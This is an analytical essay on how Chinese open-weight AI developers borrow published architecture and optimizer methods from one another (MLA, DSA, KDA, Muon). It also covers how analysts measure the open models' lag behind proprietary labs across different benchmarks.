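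A hypothetical example shows how their model works. Suppose research costs a firm 10. One firm has a 50 percent chance of success, and with two firms the chance that at least one succeeds is 75 percent. Without patents, each firm gets half of an invention's value, whichever firm makes it. A second firm's research adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success, so it benefits society if the invention is worth more than 40. But the second firm receives only half of that benefit, so it will wait and copy unless the invention is worth more than 80.

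Now suppose each invention makes possible another of the same value, and so on. The second firm's research then also raises the chance of reaching all the later inventions, and the firm will get a share of those too. With the same numbers, its research benefits society if each invention is worth more than 30, and the firm does the research if each is worth more than 40. The range in which copying discourages useful research shrinks from 40 units to 10. Copying can still discourage the first firm, which in this simple version won't invest unless an invention is worth more than 40, although its research would benefit society above 20.

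When each invention builds on the last, a patent can slow innovation because its owner can block the next invention. The owner could sell a rival a licence, but may ask for too much because it doesn't know how much the rival expects to earn. Bessen and Maskin show that society can be better off without patents under these conditions, and that even an inventor may gain from being copied. The inventor earns less from the current invention but gets more opportunities to profit from later ones. They also cite evidence that after American courts strengthened software patents in the 1980s and 1990s, the firms that acquired most of them reduced their research spending relative to sales.

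Language models build on earlier ones, so this argument is relevant to AI, but proprietary labs rely mainly on secrecy rather than patents. A secret does less harm than a patent because a rival that discovers the same method independently can use it, but more harm because it may never come out, while a patent has to describe the invention. Bessen and Maskin leave out inventions that firms can easily keep secret, so their model doesn't settle which effect is larger.

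In their model, the benefit of copying also depends on firms pursuing different ideas. The contests suggest that sharing can reduce this variety, since people who see a good solution tend to pursue similar ones.

Bessen and Maskin assume that copying takes time or requires special skills, so the inventor keeps some revenue. They agree that inventors would need protection if anyone could copy an invention instantly and for free. A published method fits their assumption because a rival still has to train a model with it. Copying published weights is much closer to instant and free, so the economic case for sharing is stronger for methods than for weights. The short delay before Moonshot and Z.ai release a new model's weights protects only some of their revenue.

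## How Chinese developers have built on one another's methods

Several of the leading Chinese models of 2026 use methods that a rival company published first, and their technical reports often cite the source. Most of the borrowing concerns a model's architecture (how its layers store and pass on information) or its optimizer (the procedure that adjusts its weights during training). Unlike distillation, this borrowing doesn't require access to a proprietary model's outputs. The citations don't show how much time or computing power the borrower saved.

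### Compressed attention

Attention compares each new token with the earlier ones. To avoid repeating work, the software stores two lists of numbers for every earlier token, a key for making the comparison and a value that holds the information to pass on. For a long text, these lists can fill much of a chip's memory. Attention runs as many parallel copies, called heads, and in the original design each head has its own keys and values.

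DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention (MLA) instead stores one short compressed list per token, from which every head derives its keys and values. DeepSeek introduced it in May 2024 with its V2 model. Moonshot used it in July 2025, and *Kimi K2* (2025) describes the design as similar to that of DeepSeek-V3. But Moonshot halved the number of heads, from 128 to 64, because doubling them would require 83 percent more computation to run the model on a text of 128,000 tokens and would reduce its error in predicting text by only 0.5 to 1.2 percent, according to *Read on Kimi-K2* (jianyuh, 2025).

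Z.ai adopted MLA for GLM-5 in February 2026, with further changes. DeepSeek had chosen its number of attention heads to suit Nvidia's H800 chip, and Z.ai considered that number wrong for other hardware. Z.ai used a third fewer heads and made each one larger, which kept the computation needed for training the same but reduced the computation needed to generate text. Moonshot and Z.ai did not have to invent MLA, but each had to run experiments to fit it to its own model and chips.

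### Sparse attention

MLA makes each stored entry smaller, but the model still has to compare every new token with all the earlier ones. DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA), released in September 2025 with V3.2-Exp, reduces the number of comparisons. A small component called the indexer gives each earlier token a rough score, and the main attention calculation uses only the tokens with the highest scores. DSA can select tokens from anywhere in the text, whereas an older shortcut, sliding-window attention, uses only the most recent tokens and so can miss an important sentence from much earlier.

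DeepSeek added DSA to a model it had already trained with ordinary attention. It first trained only the indexer, then trained the whole model to work with the indexer's selections. Z.ai followed the same two steps with GLM-5 and reports that DSA cuts attention computation on long texts by a factor of 1.5 to 2.

Moonshot adopted DSA in Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it launched in October 2026. Kimi K3 had 93 layers, of which 69 used Moonshot's own linear attention and 24 used MLA. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, K3.1 Pro keeps the 69 linear-attention layers and replaces the 24 MLA layers with DSA. Each DSA layer uses at most 2,048 earlier tokens at a time, about 0.2 percent of a million-token text. DeepSeek had built DSA on top of MLA, so Moonshot's earlier use of MLA probably made the change easier. Moonshot had also worked with DSA before adopting it. *Dissecting the Kimi K3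 Technical Report* describes a test in which Kimi K3 rewrote the chip-level code for DSA and cut its running time by 55.1 percent.

### How much Z.ai saved

Z.ai adapted GLM-5 to DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA) with 20 billion tokens of training. DeepSeek had used 943.7 billion for V3.2, about 47 times as many. The adapted model scored higher than the original on one long-text test (86.0 against 79.7) and lower on another (63.0 against 66.3). When Z.ai fine-tuned both versions on the same data, they performed equally well.

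The 47-fold difference is the most specific figure available for what one open developer saved by following another, but much of it may come from Z.ai's choice of a shorter run rather than from anything it learned from DeepSeek. If 20 billion tokens were enough for Z.ai, DeepSeek could probably have stopped much earlier too. DeepSeek's longer run may also have improved V3.2 in other ways, since it trained the whole model on more text.

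The 20 billion tokens also leave out most of Z.ai's own work. The warm-up stage, in which Z.ai trained the indexer, took another 2.8 billion. Z.ai had already tried DSA on a smaller model, GLM-4.7-Flash, using 150 billion tokens. And it had tested four alternatives to DSA on a model with 9 billion parameters, training each on 190 billion tokens. The rule of thumb of six calculations per active parameter per token gives a rough idea of the costs:

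| Work | Tokens | Active parameters | Calculations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek adapts V3.2 to DSA | 943.7 billion | 37 billion | 2.1 × 10^23 |
| Z.ai adapts GLM-5 to DSA | 20 billion | 40 billion | 4.8 × 10^21 |
| Z.ai tests four alternatives | 760 billion | 9 billion | 4.1 × 10^22 |

By this estimate, Z.ai used between eight and nine times as much compute to test the alternatives as to adapt GLM-5. The two together come to about 22 percent of the compute DeepSeek used for its adaptation alone. The rule of thumb leaves out the attention calculation itself, which takes a lot of compute with long texts, and the table has no figure for the experiments DeepSeek ran while inventing DSA.

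Z.ai probably saved the most by not having to come up with the indexer or run experiments to find out which versions of it failed. DeepSeek hasn't published what that work cost. The shorter adaptation saved relatively little, because Z.ai trained GLM-5's base model on 28.5 trillion tokens and an extra 924 billion would have added about 3 percent.

### Linear attention

Linear attention summarises the text so far in a fixed-size table, so processing the millionth token takes no more work than the tenth, as *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* explains. In Kimi K3, each head's table has 128 rows and 128 columns. The disadvantage is that the table can't hold every detail of a long text.

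Moonshot's version is Kimi Delta Attention (KDA). For each new token, it looks up what the table already holds under that token's key, compares that with the new value and writes in only the difference. Older information gradually fades. KDA modifies Gated DeltaNet, an earlier method that Alibaba used in its Qwen3-Next model. In Gated DeltaNet, everything in a head's table fades at the same rate. SemiAnalysis explains that KDA has a separate rate for each channel, so a head can keep some kinds of information longer than others.

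Moonshot tried KDA in October 2025 in Kimi Linear, a test model with 48 billion parameters, and then scaled it up for K3. Both models also have roughly one full-attention layer for every three KDA layers, to recover details that the tables lose.

Z.ai then used Moonshot's KDA in GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller model that it released in the second half of 2026. Raschka counts 34 KDA layers and 11 layers that combine DeepSeek's MLA and DSA in *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes*.

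### Connections between layers

GLM-5.3-Flash also uses DeepSeek's method of passing information from layer to layer. In a standard Transformer, each layer adds its result to a running total, and the next layer works from that total. After dozens of layers, the early results make up only a small part of the total. Researchers at ByteDance proposed Hyper-Connections, which keep several running totals side by side and learn how to mix them. DeepSeek found that training often became unstable in models with many such layers.

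DeepSeek's fix, which it used in V4, is the manifold-constrained hyper-connection, or mHC. If X_l stands for the running totals before layer l, the update is

X_(l+1) = B_l·X_l + C_l·F_l(A_l·X_l)

A_l combines the totals into a single input, F_l is the layer, and C_l distributes the layer's output among the totals. B_l mixes the old totals. In the original version, B_l could contain any numbers, so repeated mixing could make the totals grow without limit. DeepSeek requires the entries of B_l to be zero or more, and each row and column to add up to 1. Each new total then starts as a weighted average of the old ones, so the mixing can't make the totals grow, however many layers the model has.

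Moonshot addressed the same weakness with a different design, Attention Residuals, in which a layer receives a combination of earlier layers' outputs, weighted by values the model learns. Raschka reports that this adds about 4 percent to the cost of training K3 and 2 percent to the cost of running it. Both designs were public when Z.ai chose DeepSeek's.

Moonshot also built on DeepSeek's method for dividing work among the experts in a mixture-of-experts model. Training goes badly if a few experts receive most of the tokens. DeepSeek-V3 corrects this by raising or lowering each expert's score by a fixed amount. K3, which uses only 16 of its 896 experts per token, calculates the correction directly from the distribution of scores, so it reacts faster when the load changes. K3 also borrowed from outside China. Raschka identifies its expert design as essentially the one in Nemotron 3 Ultra, from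 the American chipmaker Nvidia.

### The Muon optimizer

At each step of training, the optimizer works out how to change the weights. The standard optimizer, AdamW, sets the size of the change separately for each weight. Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues published in 2024, works on a whole table of weights at once and rescales the change so that no single pattern dominates. Moonshot adapted Muon to larger models in its Moonlight project in February 2025, then used it to train K2.

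Muon may be the most valuable method the group has shared. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report from the Russian search company Yandex, cites research in which Muon matched AdamW's results with about half the computation. Muon needs extra communication between chips, and the saving is unlikely to be that large in every case. But even a 10 percent saving across pretraining would be several times larger than what Z.ai could have saved by adapting GLM-5 to DSA with fewer tokens.

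Muon caused new problems as companies scaled it up, and they published their solutions. When Moonshot trained K2, some attention scores could grow out of control, so it added a step that limits them. Z.ai found that with Muon, MLA scored 48.9 on the reasoning test BBH, compared with 53.3 for the attention design it had used before. Muon was treating the weights of all the attention heads as one table. When Z.ai applied Muon to each head's weights separately, MLA's score rose to 51.8. The attention scores also stayed stable without a limit like Moonshot's.

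DeepSeek adopted Muon for V4 in April 2026 and credited both Jordan's group and Moonshot. In July, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) listed "Per-Head Muon", which applies Muon to each head separately, among the model's improvements. DeepSeek then made the same change for its next model. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the per-head version works better than the original method and that GLM-5 and Kimi K3 had also validated this.

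Moonshot's announcement doesn't credit Z.ai, and DeepSeek also cites theoretical work, so each company may have had the idea independently. But successful trials in three models are useful to whoever trains the next one. A proprietary lab that finds something similar has only its own results to rely on.

### How long methods take to spread

| Method | First published | Later model that used it | Delay |
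|---|---|---|---|
| MLA | DeepSeek-V2, May 2024 | Kimi K2, July 2025 | 14 months |
| Muon for large models | Moonlight, February 2025 | DeepSeek-V4, April 2026 | 14 months |
| DSA | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, September 2025 | GLM-5, February 2026 | 5 months |
| DSA | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, September 2025 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | 13 months |
| Per-head Muon | GLM-5, February 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 5 months |

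These delays run from one release to another, so they overstate how long the borrower took to decide. Moonshot must have chosen MLA well before it released K2 in July 2025, because it had to train the model first. But the delays are still long compared with the open group's lag of about three months. A company that publishes a better design helps its peers with their next model or the one after, and by then a proprietary lab may be using the design too.

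### Failed experiments and disagreements

Published failures can save rivals money too, and MiniMax described an expensive one in October 2025. Its earlier model, MiniMax-Text-01, had combined linear with full attention to save computing power. For M2, MiniMax went back to full attention in every layer. Haohai Sun explains in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* that the combined design had looked as good as full attention on the usual tests, but at a larger scale it was clearly worse at problems that require connecting several pieces of information. MiniMax devised a test for this weakness and improved the design until it passed. But Sun couldn't tell whether the test would still predict real performance in a bigger model, and finding out would have taken a great deal of computing power.

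MiniMax also tried to convert a trained model to sliding-window attention. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports that MiniMax trained many versions on hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens, and that all of them got worse at finding and combining information in long texts. Sun's explanation is that a model's long-range attention patterns form early in training and later training can hardly change them.

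Other developers noticed but drew different conclusions. In *Trouble in LA LA Land*, tscholak (2025), whose team had bet on such combined designs, describes wondering that week whether it was about to waste a lot of computing power. Within days, people online had decided that efficient attention was dead, a stronger claim than MiniMax had made. Moonshot released Kimi Linear the same month.

Z.ai's tests for GLM-5 included a conversion to sliding-window attention much like the one that had failed at MiniMax, and it failed too. On RULER, a test of long texts, the score at 128,000 tokens fell from 75.3 to 44.9. Z.ai may have run this test before Sun's post appeared, but the result suggests that publishing a failure doesn't always prevent others from repeating it. Sun had thought it nearly impossible to identify every part of a model that needs full attention. Z.ai went further than MiniMax by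 using an automated search to choose which layers should keep it, and the score recovered to 69.6.

Z.ai also tested Gated DeltaNet, KDA's predecessor, and the score fell to 64.0. Yet within the year Z.ai was using KDA in GLM-5.3-Flash. The two may be consistent, because in the earlier test Z.ai had converted a model that was already trained. MiniMax changed course too. VentureBeat reported in May 2026 that MiniMax's next model, M3, would have a new form of sparse attention. A negative result in this field may hold only for the method, model size and way of training tested.

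The companies also disagree about how to represent word order. Attention alone ignores the order of tokens, so developers usually add a position signal to the keys. *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (2026) reports that in models combining two kinds of attention, the full-attention layers used to have the standard signal, then had a partial version in models from Alibaba's Qwen team, and have none in more recent models. Moonshot removed the signal from every layer of K3 and relies on the fading in the KDA layers to indicate order. Raschka knows of no earlier frontier-level model without the signal. DeepSeek kept it on part of each stored entry in V4.1-Flash, which came out after Moonshot's report on K3.

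### Measured gains outside the group

Most of these reports describe a finished model, so they don't show how much each borrowed method contributed. Moonshot estimates that K3 turns computing power into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2, but that figure combines the effects of its new architecture, data and training methods.

Yandex provides better evidence because it tested Moonshot's methods separately. In models with 5 to 15 billion parameters, replacing Gated DeltaNet with KDA raised mathematics scores by 2 to 6 percentage points and scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, by 5 points. Attention Residuals added about 3 points on MMLU-Pro and 4.9 on a test of school mathematics. These results are more convincing than a developer's tests of its own invention because Yandex had no stake in making Moonshot look good, but they come from fairly small models.

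Yandex also compared the gains from better architecture and better data. It began with Alibaba's Qwen3-Next design and an older set of training data, then made one group of changes at a time and trained each version on 2 trillion tokens. Better data raised the average score by 3.9 points. The new architecture, including both of Moonshot's methods, added 1.7, and better training settings added 0.5. The Chinese developers mostly share architecture, which gave less than half the gain of data in this test, though the order of the changes could affect these numbers.

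Outsiders can copy a published model's methods and also improve the model itself. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) compared 189 official releases with 1,792 versions that other people had fine-tuned or otherwise derived from them. At every size, the best derived versions repeatedly matched or beat the official ones on standard tests, though their advantage was smaller for larger models.

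This probably overstates what outsiders add. The best of 1,792 attempts will tend to beat the best of 189 even if the typical attempt is no better. People who fine-tune a model for a public leaderboard may also raise its score without making it more capable. The scores end in March 2025, before Kimi K2, and the "large" group starts at 30 billion parameters, about a hundredth of the size of K3. If the trend continues at larger sizes, outsiders can do little to improve the models that matter most for the frontier.

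Jin and colleagues also found that developers in China copied more language-model projects on the code-sharing site GitHub after new American restrictions. Weekly copies rose by 0.143 per project, compared with 0.012 for American developers. But the study inferred developers' countries crudely, from the time of day, and copying a project doesn't mean improving it.

### What the reports leave out

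DeepSeek's latest report illustrates how much of a model's quality comes from things rivals can't copy. V4.1-Flash has about a third as many parameters as the larger V4 model, yet its base version is comparable in knowledge, reasoning and coding. DeepSeek attributes this partly to better training data. The important changes in post-training were to its automated system for producing practice tasks and to the software environments in which the model attempts them, and DeepSeek used no new algorithm. It describes the system, but a rival that wants the same benefit has to build its own and generate its own tasks.

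The details of reinforcement learning are also hard to reproduce. For K3, Moonshot trained nine specialist models and combined them into one, and it created 51.2 million temporary virtual computers for training and testing. These figures give a rival some idea of the scale of the work, but they don't include the tasks or the rules for scoring them. Only two months earlier, Lambert had complained that nobody had published a full recipe for large mixture-of-experts models.

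Public reports often omit even basic settings. Yandex needed a formula for the learning rate, which controls how much the weights change at each step, and found an explicit one in only one public report, for a model called Laguna. After a rough adjustment for a difference in training schedule, that formula gave a rate less than half the one Yandex had derived from its own experiments. When Yandex tried its own rate in a large model, training became unstable in a way it hadn't seen in smaller models, and Yandex had to develop a fix. The project took about six months, even though Yandex could take its attention design, layer connections and optimizer from published work.

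Companies share their internal tools unevenly. With K3, Moonshot released fast chip-level code for attention, a library for communication between chips and tools for running many agents, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). It also contributed code to vLLM, a widely used program for running models, so that a model with KDA can reuse its work on text it has already processed. Sun had named such reuse as one of the unsolved problems that made linear attention impractical at MiniMax. The code may save the next company that wants to use KDA more effort than the report does.

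### Whether shared designs narrow the range of ideas

Open developers seem to gain most from sharing if they keep trying different things (see the previous sections), but the evidence on whether they do is mixed. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash now use almost the same attention design, with about three KDA layers for every DSA layer. A year earlier, Moonshot's models had no DSA layers and Z.ai's had no KDA layers.

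Some of this convergence might have happened without sharing. The companies are all short of chips, so they look for ways to handle long texts with less computation. Yutong Zhang, Moonshot's president, told the World Economic Forum that the company couldn't simply add computing power and had to concentrate on "fundamental research and efficiency", Fortune reported.

These developers also still take rival approaches. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash uses a sparse attention design instead of linear attention. Some layers reuse the stored entries and selections of earlier ones, and DeepSeek credits other published methods for parts of the idea. DeepSeek and Moonshot connect their layers differently and disagree about position signals and model size. Moonshot's K3 uses 104 billion parameters for each token, more than twice as many as DeepSeek's larger V4 model. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical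 Report*, Moonshot warns that if open developers keep refining their post-training on base models of similar size, their results will converge and the best closed models will pull further ahead.

However, nearly all of this variety comes from attempts to make one kind of model cheaper. Every leading model in the group is a mixture-of-experts Transformer, and Raschka describes Attention Residuals as the only component change in K3 that isn't meant to improve efficiency. If the next large advance requires a very different design, the group's record so far gives little reason to expect these developers to produce it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may be no more adventurous, but they don't publish enough about their models for outsiders to tell.

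## What the measured gap says about speed

The open group is moving faster than the proprietary labs only if its lag is shrinking. Estimates based on published lags range from slightly slower than those labs to about 40 percent faster, largely because analysts start from different models and use different tests.

### Turning a lag into a speed

Let f(t) be the best score of any proprietary model on date t, and o(t) the best score of any open-weight model. If the open group is behind by L(t), its score today equals the proprietary score of L(t) ago:

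o(t) = f(t − L(t))

Differentiating both sides gives the rate at which the open group improves:

o′(t) = f′(t − L(t))·(1 − L′(t))

The first factor is the frontier's pace at the earlier date, and the second depends on how the lag is changing. If the lag is constant, L′ is zero and the open group advances at the frontier's earlier pace. If the lag shrinks by three days a month, L′ is about −0.1, and the open group makes the same progress about 10 percent faster than the proprietary labs did.

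The formula compares the open group's pace with the proprietary labs' earlier pace, not their current pace. If the labs suddenly doubled their pace, as METR's estimate suggests Anthropic may have done in 2026, an open group with a steady three-month lag would double its pace three months later. Until then, it would move at half the labs' speed, and the gap in scores would widen even though the lag stayed the same.

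Real scores jump when someone releases a better model, so speed has to be averaged between two dates. Between dates t₁ and t₂, the open group covers (t₂ − t₁) + (L₁ − L₂) days of frontier progress, where L₁ and L₂ are its lags behind the frontier, in days, on those dates. Dividing that by t₂ − t₁ gives the group's average speed relative to the frontier's earlier pace.

### Lags at release

Raschka measured lags on the Progress Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The index uses item response theory, a statistical method developed for exams, to estimate the ability of each model and the difficulty of each test together, so it can compare models released years apart. For each major open model, the lag is the time between the first day a publicly available proprietary model had scored at least as high and the day the open model's weights became public.

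| Open model | Weights public | Lag at release | Date when the frontier reached that score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 23 July 2024 | 71 days | 13 May 2024 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 130 days | 12 September 2024 |
| Kimi K3 | 27 July 2026 (planned date) | 95 days | 23 April 2026 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November 2026 | 64 days | 1 September 2026 |

From R1 to K3.1 Pro, 653 days passed and the open group's lag fell by 66 days. The group therefore covered 719 days of frontier progress in that time, about 10 percent faster than the proprietary labs had. With Llama 3.1 405B as the starting point instead, it covered 841 days of progress in 834 days, less than 1 percent faster.

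The difference comes from the 181 days between Llama and R1, when the open group made only 122 days of progress. R1 is arguably the better starting point for this question, because most of the borrowing among Chinese developers happened after it. But R1 also had the longest lag of the four, and a series that starts from an unusually long lag tends to show improvement.

The result is just as sensitive to the last model. K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier, on 1 September. If K3.1 Pro had scored 323, as Amazon's Ergo did, it would have matched Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June, and its lag would have been 148 days. The open group would then have been about 3 percent slower than the frontier since R1, instead of faster. That 14-point difference is less than half of K3.1 Pro's distance from the leading proprietary model.

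### Why the lag had grown to 93 days by December

By 3 December, Raschka put the open group 93 days behind, although K3.1 Pro had been 64 days behind on 4 November. The lag grew because another 29 days had passed without a better open model. Ergo came out on 1 December but scored lower. Between record-setting releases, the lag grows by one day every day, so L′ is 1 and the open group's measured speed is zero. The next record-setting model then cuts the lag all at once.

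Lags measured at release therefore show the open group at its best. If no other open model overtook Kimi K3 before K3.1 Pro arrived, the lag grew from 95 days in late July to about 195 in early November, averaging 145 days. When the earlier comparisons are extended to 3 December, the open group's speed advantage since R1 falls from 10 percent to 5 percent, and its progress since Llama is 2.5 percent slower than the frontier's.

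Counting from K3.1 Pro's launch instead of the release of its weights would shorten its lag by two weeks at most.

### Average lags

Averaging the gap over many dates avoids most of the problem with release dates. Epoch AI calculates such an average with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method behind the index, which makes no assumption about how capabilities grow over time.

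In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open models had been 3.5 months behind on average since January 2023, with a 90 percent interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. The lag had varied a lot. Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best proprietary model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini. For January to May 2026, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months. The midpoints of the two periods are about 21 months apart, so an increase of half a month implies that open models advanced about 2 percent more slowly than the frontier. That difference is far too small to distinguish from no change, especially because Epoch AI averaged across score levels the first time and across days the second.

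Epoch AI treats an open model as having caught up unless the proprietary model is significantly better. When it required the open model's estimated score to be higher, the average lag for 2026 rose from four months to six. The looser rule avoids treating random variation as a real difference, but it favours open models with few test results, because their wide margins of error make it harder to show that a proprietary model is better.

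An open model's score usually falls between those of two proprietary models, so an analyst must also choose which of the two to count the lag from. Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's scale. OpenAI's GPT-5, released the previous August, scored 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November, scored 153.5. K2.6's lag is more than eight months counted from GPT-5 but five counted from Gemini 3 Pro. Raschka counts from the higher-scoring model, which gives the shorter lag. An analyst who makes the same choice every time can still measure speed fairly well, but lags from analysts who chose differently aren't comparable.

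### Estimates that favour open developers

Other calculations suggest that the open group is much faster. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates the lags of 23 open models that each beat every earlier open model on another Artificial Analysis scale, the Intelligence Index. DeepSeek-V3 was 9.8 months behind the frontier in December 2024, and GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind in June 2026. Those two lags imply that the open group advanced about 36 percent faster than the frontier.

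But DeepSeek released R1 only 25 days after V3. If R1 was about as far behind on this index as on Raschka's, starting the calculation from R1 would give an advantage of about 5 percent. Most of the catching up happened between V3 and R1, when DeepSeek reproduced the reasoning method behind o1. That can count as evidence of fast open progress, but it shows how quickly DeepSeek followed one breakthrough, not how fast the group has moved since.

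Mozilla used results from METR, which measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete half of the time, based on how many hours the task takes a person. Mozilla estimated that the time horizon doubled every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, and that open models were about 4.4 months behind. At those rates, open developers would be improving 41 percent faster and would catch up in about eleven months.

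Extended backwards, the same trends would put open models more than a year behind in January 2025, when R1 was 130 days behind on Raschka's measure. The two measures differ, but the gap between their results is large enough to cast doubt on the fit, which Mozilla calls a simplified reproduction. In July, scaling01 estimated that the doubling time for AI models on software tasks was about four months. A doubling time of 3.9 months is only about 3 percent faster.

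Mozilla's estimate of the current gap is more convincing than its estimate of the trend. On 1 September, the best open model was five points behind the best proprietary model on ECI. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon, so proprietary models should have been able to do tasks about twice as long. Mozilla's fit implies a similar ratio of 1.74.

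scaling01 fitted trend lines to two indexes and reached opposite conclusions. On the Intelligence Index, Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027. On ECI, they never would. Agent work and short coding problems make up 58 percent of the Intelligence Index, and developers can train for such tasks relatively easily. The Intelligence Index also has a maximum of 100, which could make progress look slower near the top, but Chinese developers still had the faster bursts of progress after scaling01 corrected for this.

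The ECI trend may have overestimated how long Chinese models would take to catch up. It predicted that they would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview in March 2027. Fable 5 has almost the same ECI score as Mythos Preview, and Kimi K3.1 Pro passed Fable 5 in November 2026, although that comparison uses the Progress Index rather than ECI.

### Why one model can have several lags

These estimates disagree partly because they cover different models. But a single model's lag can also vary by months depending on the tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both government bodies, have done some of the most careful testing.

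CAISI (2026) found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, though it looked about two months behind on the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 with proprietary models on cybersecurity tasks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covered both general and cyber abilities.

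| Open model | Tests | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Tests in DeepSeek's report | about 2 |
| | Intelligence Index (yaroslavvb) | 2.2 |
| | Short cyber tasks (UK AISI) | 5 |
| | Five subject areas (CAISI) | about 8 |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Intelligence Index (yaroslavvb) | 3.4 |
| | Cyber tasks (CAISI; UK AISI's short tasks) | 4 |
| | Four subject areas (CAISI) | 6 |
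| | Simulated network attacks (UK AISI) | just under 7 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Intelligence Index (scaling01) | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| | Progress Index (Raschka) | 3.1 |
| | ECI (scaling01) | 4.4 to 5.3 |

The Intelligence Index gives the shortest lag, or close to it, for all three models. Raschka avoided it for comparisons over time because Artificial Analysis changes the index's tests between versions.

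### Training towards public tests

Lags are short on some indexes most likely because open developers concentrate on well-known public tests. They may train on similar tasks or keep whichever changes raise the scores. A few test questions may also end up in the training data by accident.

In CAISI's tests, V4 Pro scored 90 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a public science test, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and Opus 4.6 scored 60. The gap was similar on a set of abstract puzzles that the ARC Prize Foundation keeps mostly private, where V4 Pro scored 46 percent and Opus 4.6 scored 63. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, so it couldn't have picked the ones on which V4 Pro did badly.

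The public tests may also have become too easy. V4 Pro, Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 all scored above 90 percent on CAISI's three mathematics tests, which leaves little room for a better model to score higher. This would shorten the measured lag even if DeepSeek had never trained for the tests.

Amazon's results for Ergo show a similar pattern in December 2026. Amazon ran the public software test DeepSWE and two sets of its own tasks, which it keeps out of training data:

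| Test | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (public) | 74.2 | 77.9 | 75.2 | 71.3 | 71.2 |
| Software engineering (private) | 65.4 | 58.6 | 78.7 | 85.3 | 80.8 |
| Very long tasks (private) | 20.5 | 13.1 | 72.6 | 60.1 | 44.9 |

Open models appeared to have caught up on DeepSWE, but on the very long tasks Fable 5.2 scored more than five times as high as K3.1 Pro. Even a gap that large can reflect a short lag. Both open models beat GPT-5.5 (7.3) and Claude Opus 4.8 (5.7) on these tasks, and those were among the leading proprietary models of the previous spring, so the open models were probably about six months behind at most. The gap is large because the proprietary labs improved enormously during those months.

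Epoch AI found that open models lagged proprietary ones by about seven months on a test in which models answer questions about photographs of partly built IKEA furniture. Few developers are likely to have trained for that. But the test depends on vision, and several leading open models handle only text or were developed mainly for coding.

Training models to do well on public tests makes the lag look shorter than it is, but it distorts the estimate of speed only if developers do more or less of it over time. If public tests had always made open models look three months closer than they were, the trend would still be right. If open developers have put more effort into those tests since R1, some of the 66 days they appear to have gained isn't real. Private tests would settle this, but few organisations have run the same ones on both open and proprietary models for several years.

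### Differences in how evaluators run the tests

CAISI's two assessments seem to show the lag falling from eight months to six between April and June 2026, but the second left out abstract reasoning, one of V4 Pro's weakest areas. In the first, a single set of abstract reasoning puzzles made up a fifth of the overall result, because CAISI weights each subject area equally. If that drop were a trend, the open group would have been moving at more than twice the frontier's pace.

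The measured lag also depends on the instructions given to a model. CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.ai for the mathematics tests and found that GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 percent lower without it. An evaluator who used a generic prompt would have measured a longer lag. UK AISI thinks its results slightly underestimate open models because it didn't try to find the best set-up for each one.

CAISI also tested American models with some of their safeguards switched off, so they would refuse fewer tasks. This is the right comparison for measuring what the labs can build, but it makes the lag longer than it would be against the versions ordinary customers use, at least in cybersecurity, where the safeguards block many requests.

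### The lag in cybersecurity

Cybersecurity is the only subject in which one evaluator has published comparable lags for two periods. UK AISI found that open models released between January and September 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier, and that V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 were 4 to 7 months behind in mid-2026. At the midpoints of these ranges, the lag fell from 8 months to 5.5, which would mean open models improved about 20 percent faster than the frontier, though the ranges overlap.

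The lag may have stopped shrinking since then. In October 2026, Epoch AI put GLM-5.3, then the best open model on its cyber index, six to seven months behind. The index combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*. UK AISI used different tasks, so comparing the two results doesn't prove that the lag grew.

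But there is a reason to expect the gap to grow. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 produced some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that UK AISI had ever seen. V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 matched models from before then, so their lags don't show whether open developers can match those jumps. A proprietary breakthrough increases the measured lag only gradually, as months pass without an open model matching it.

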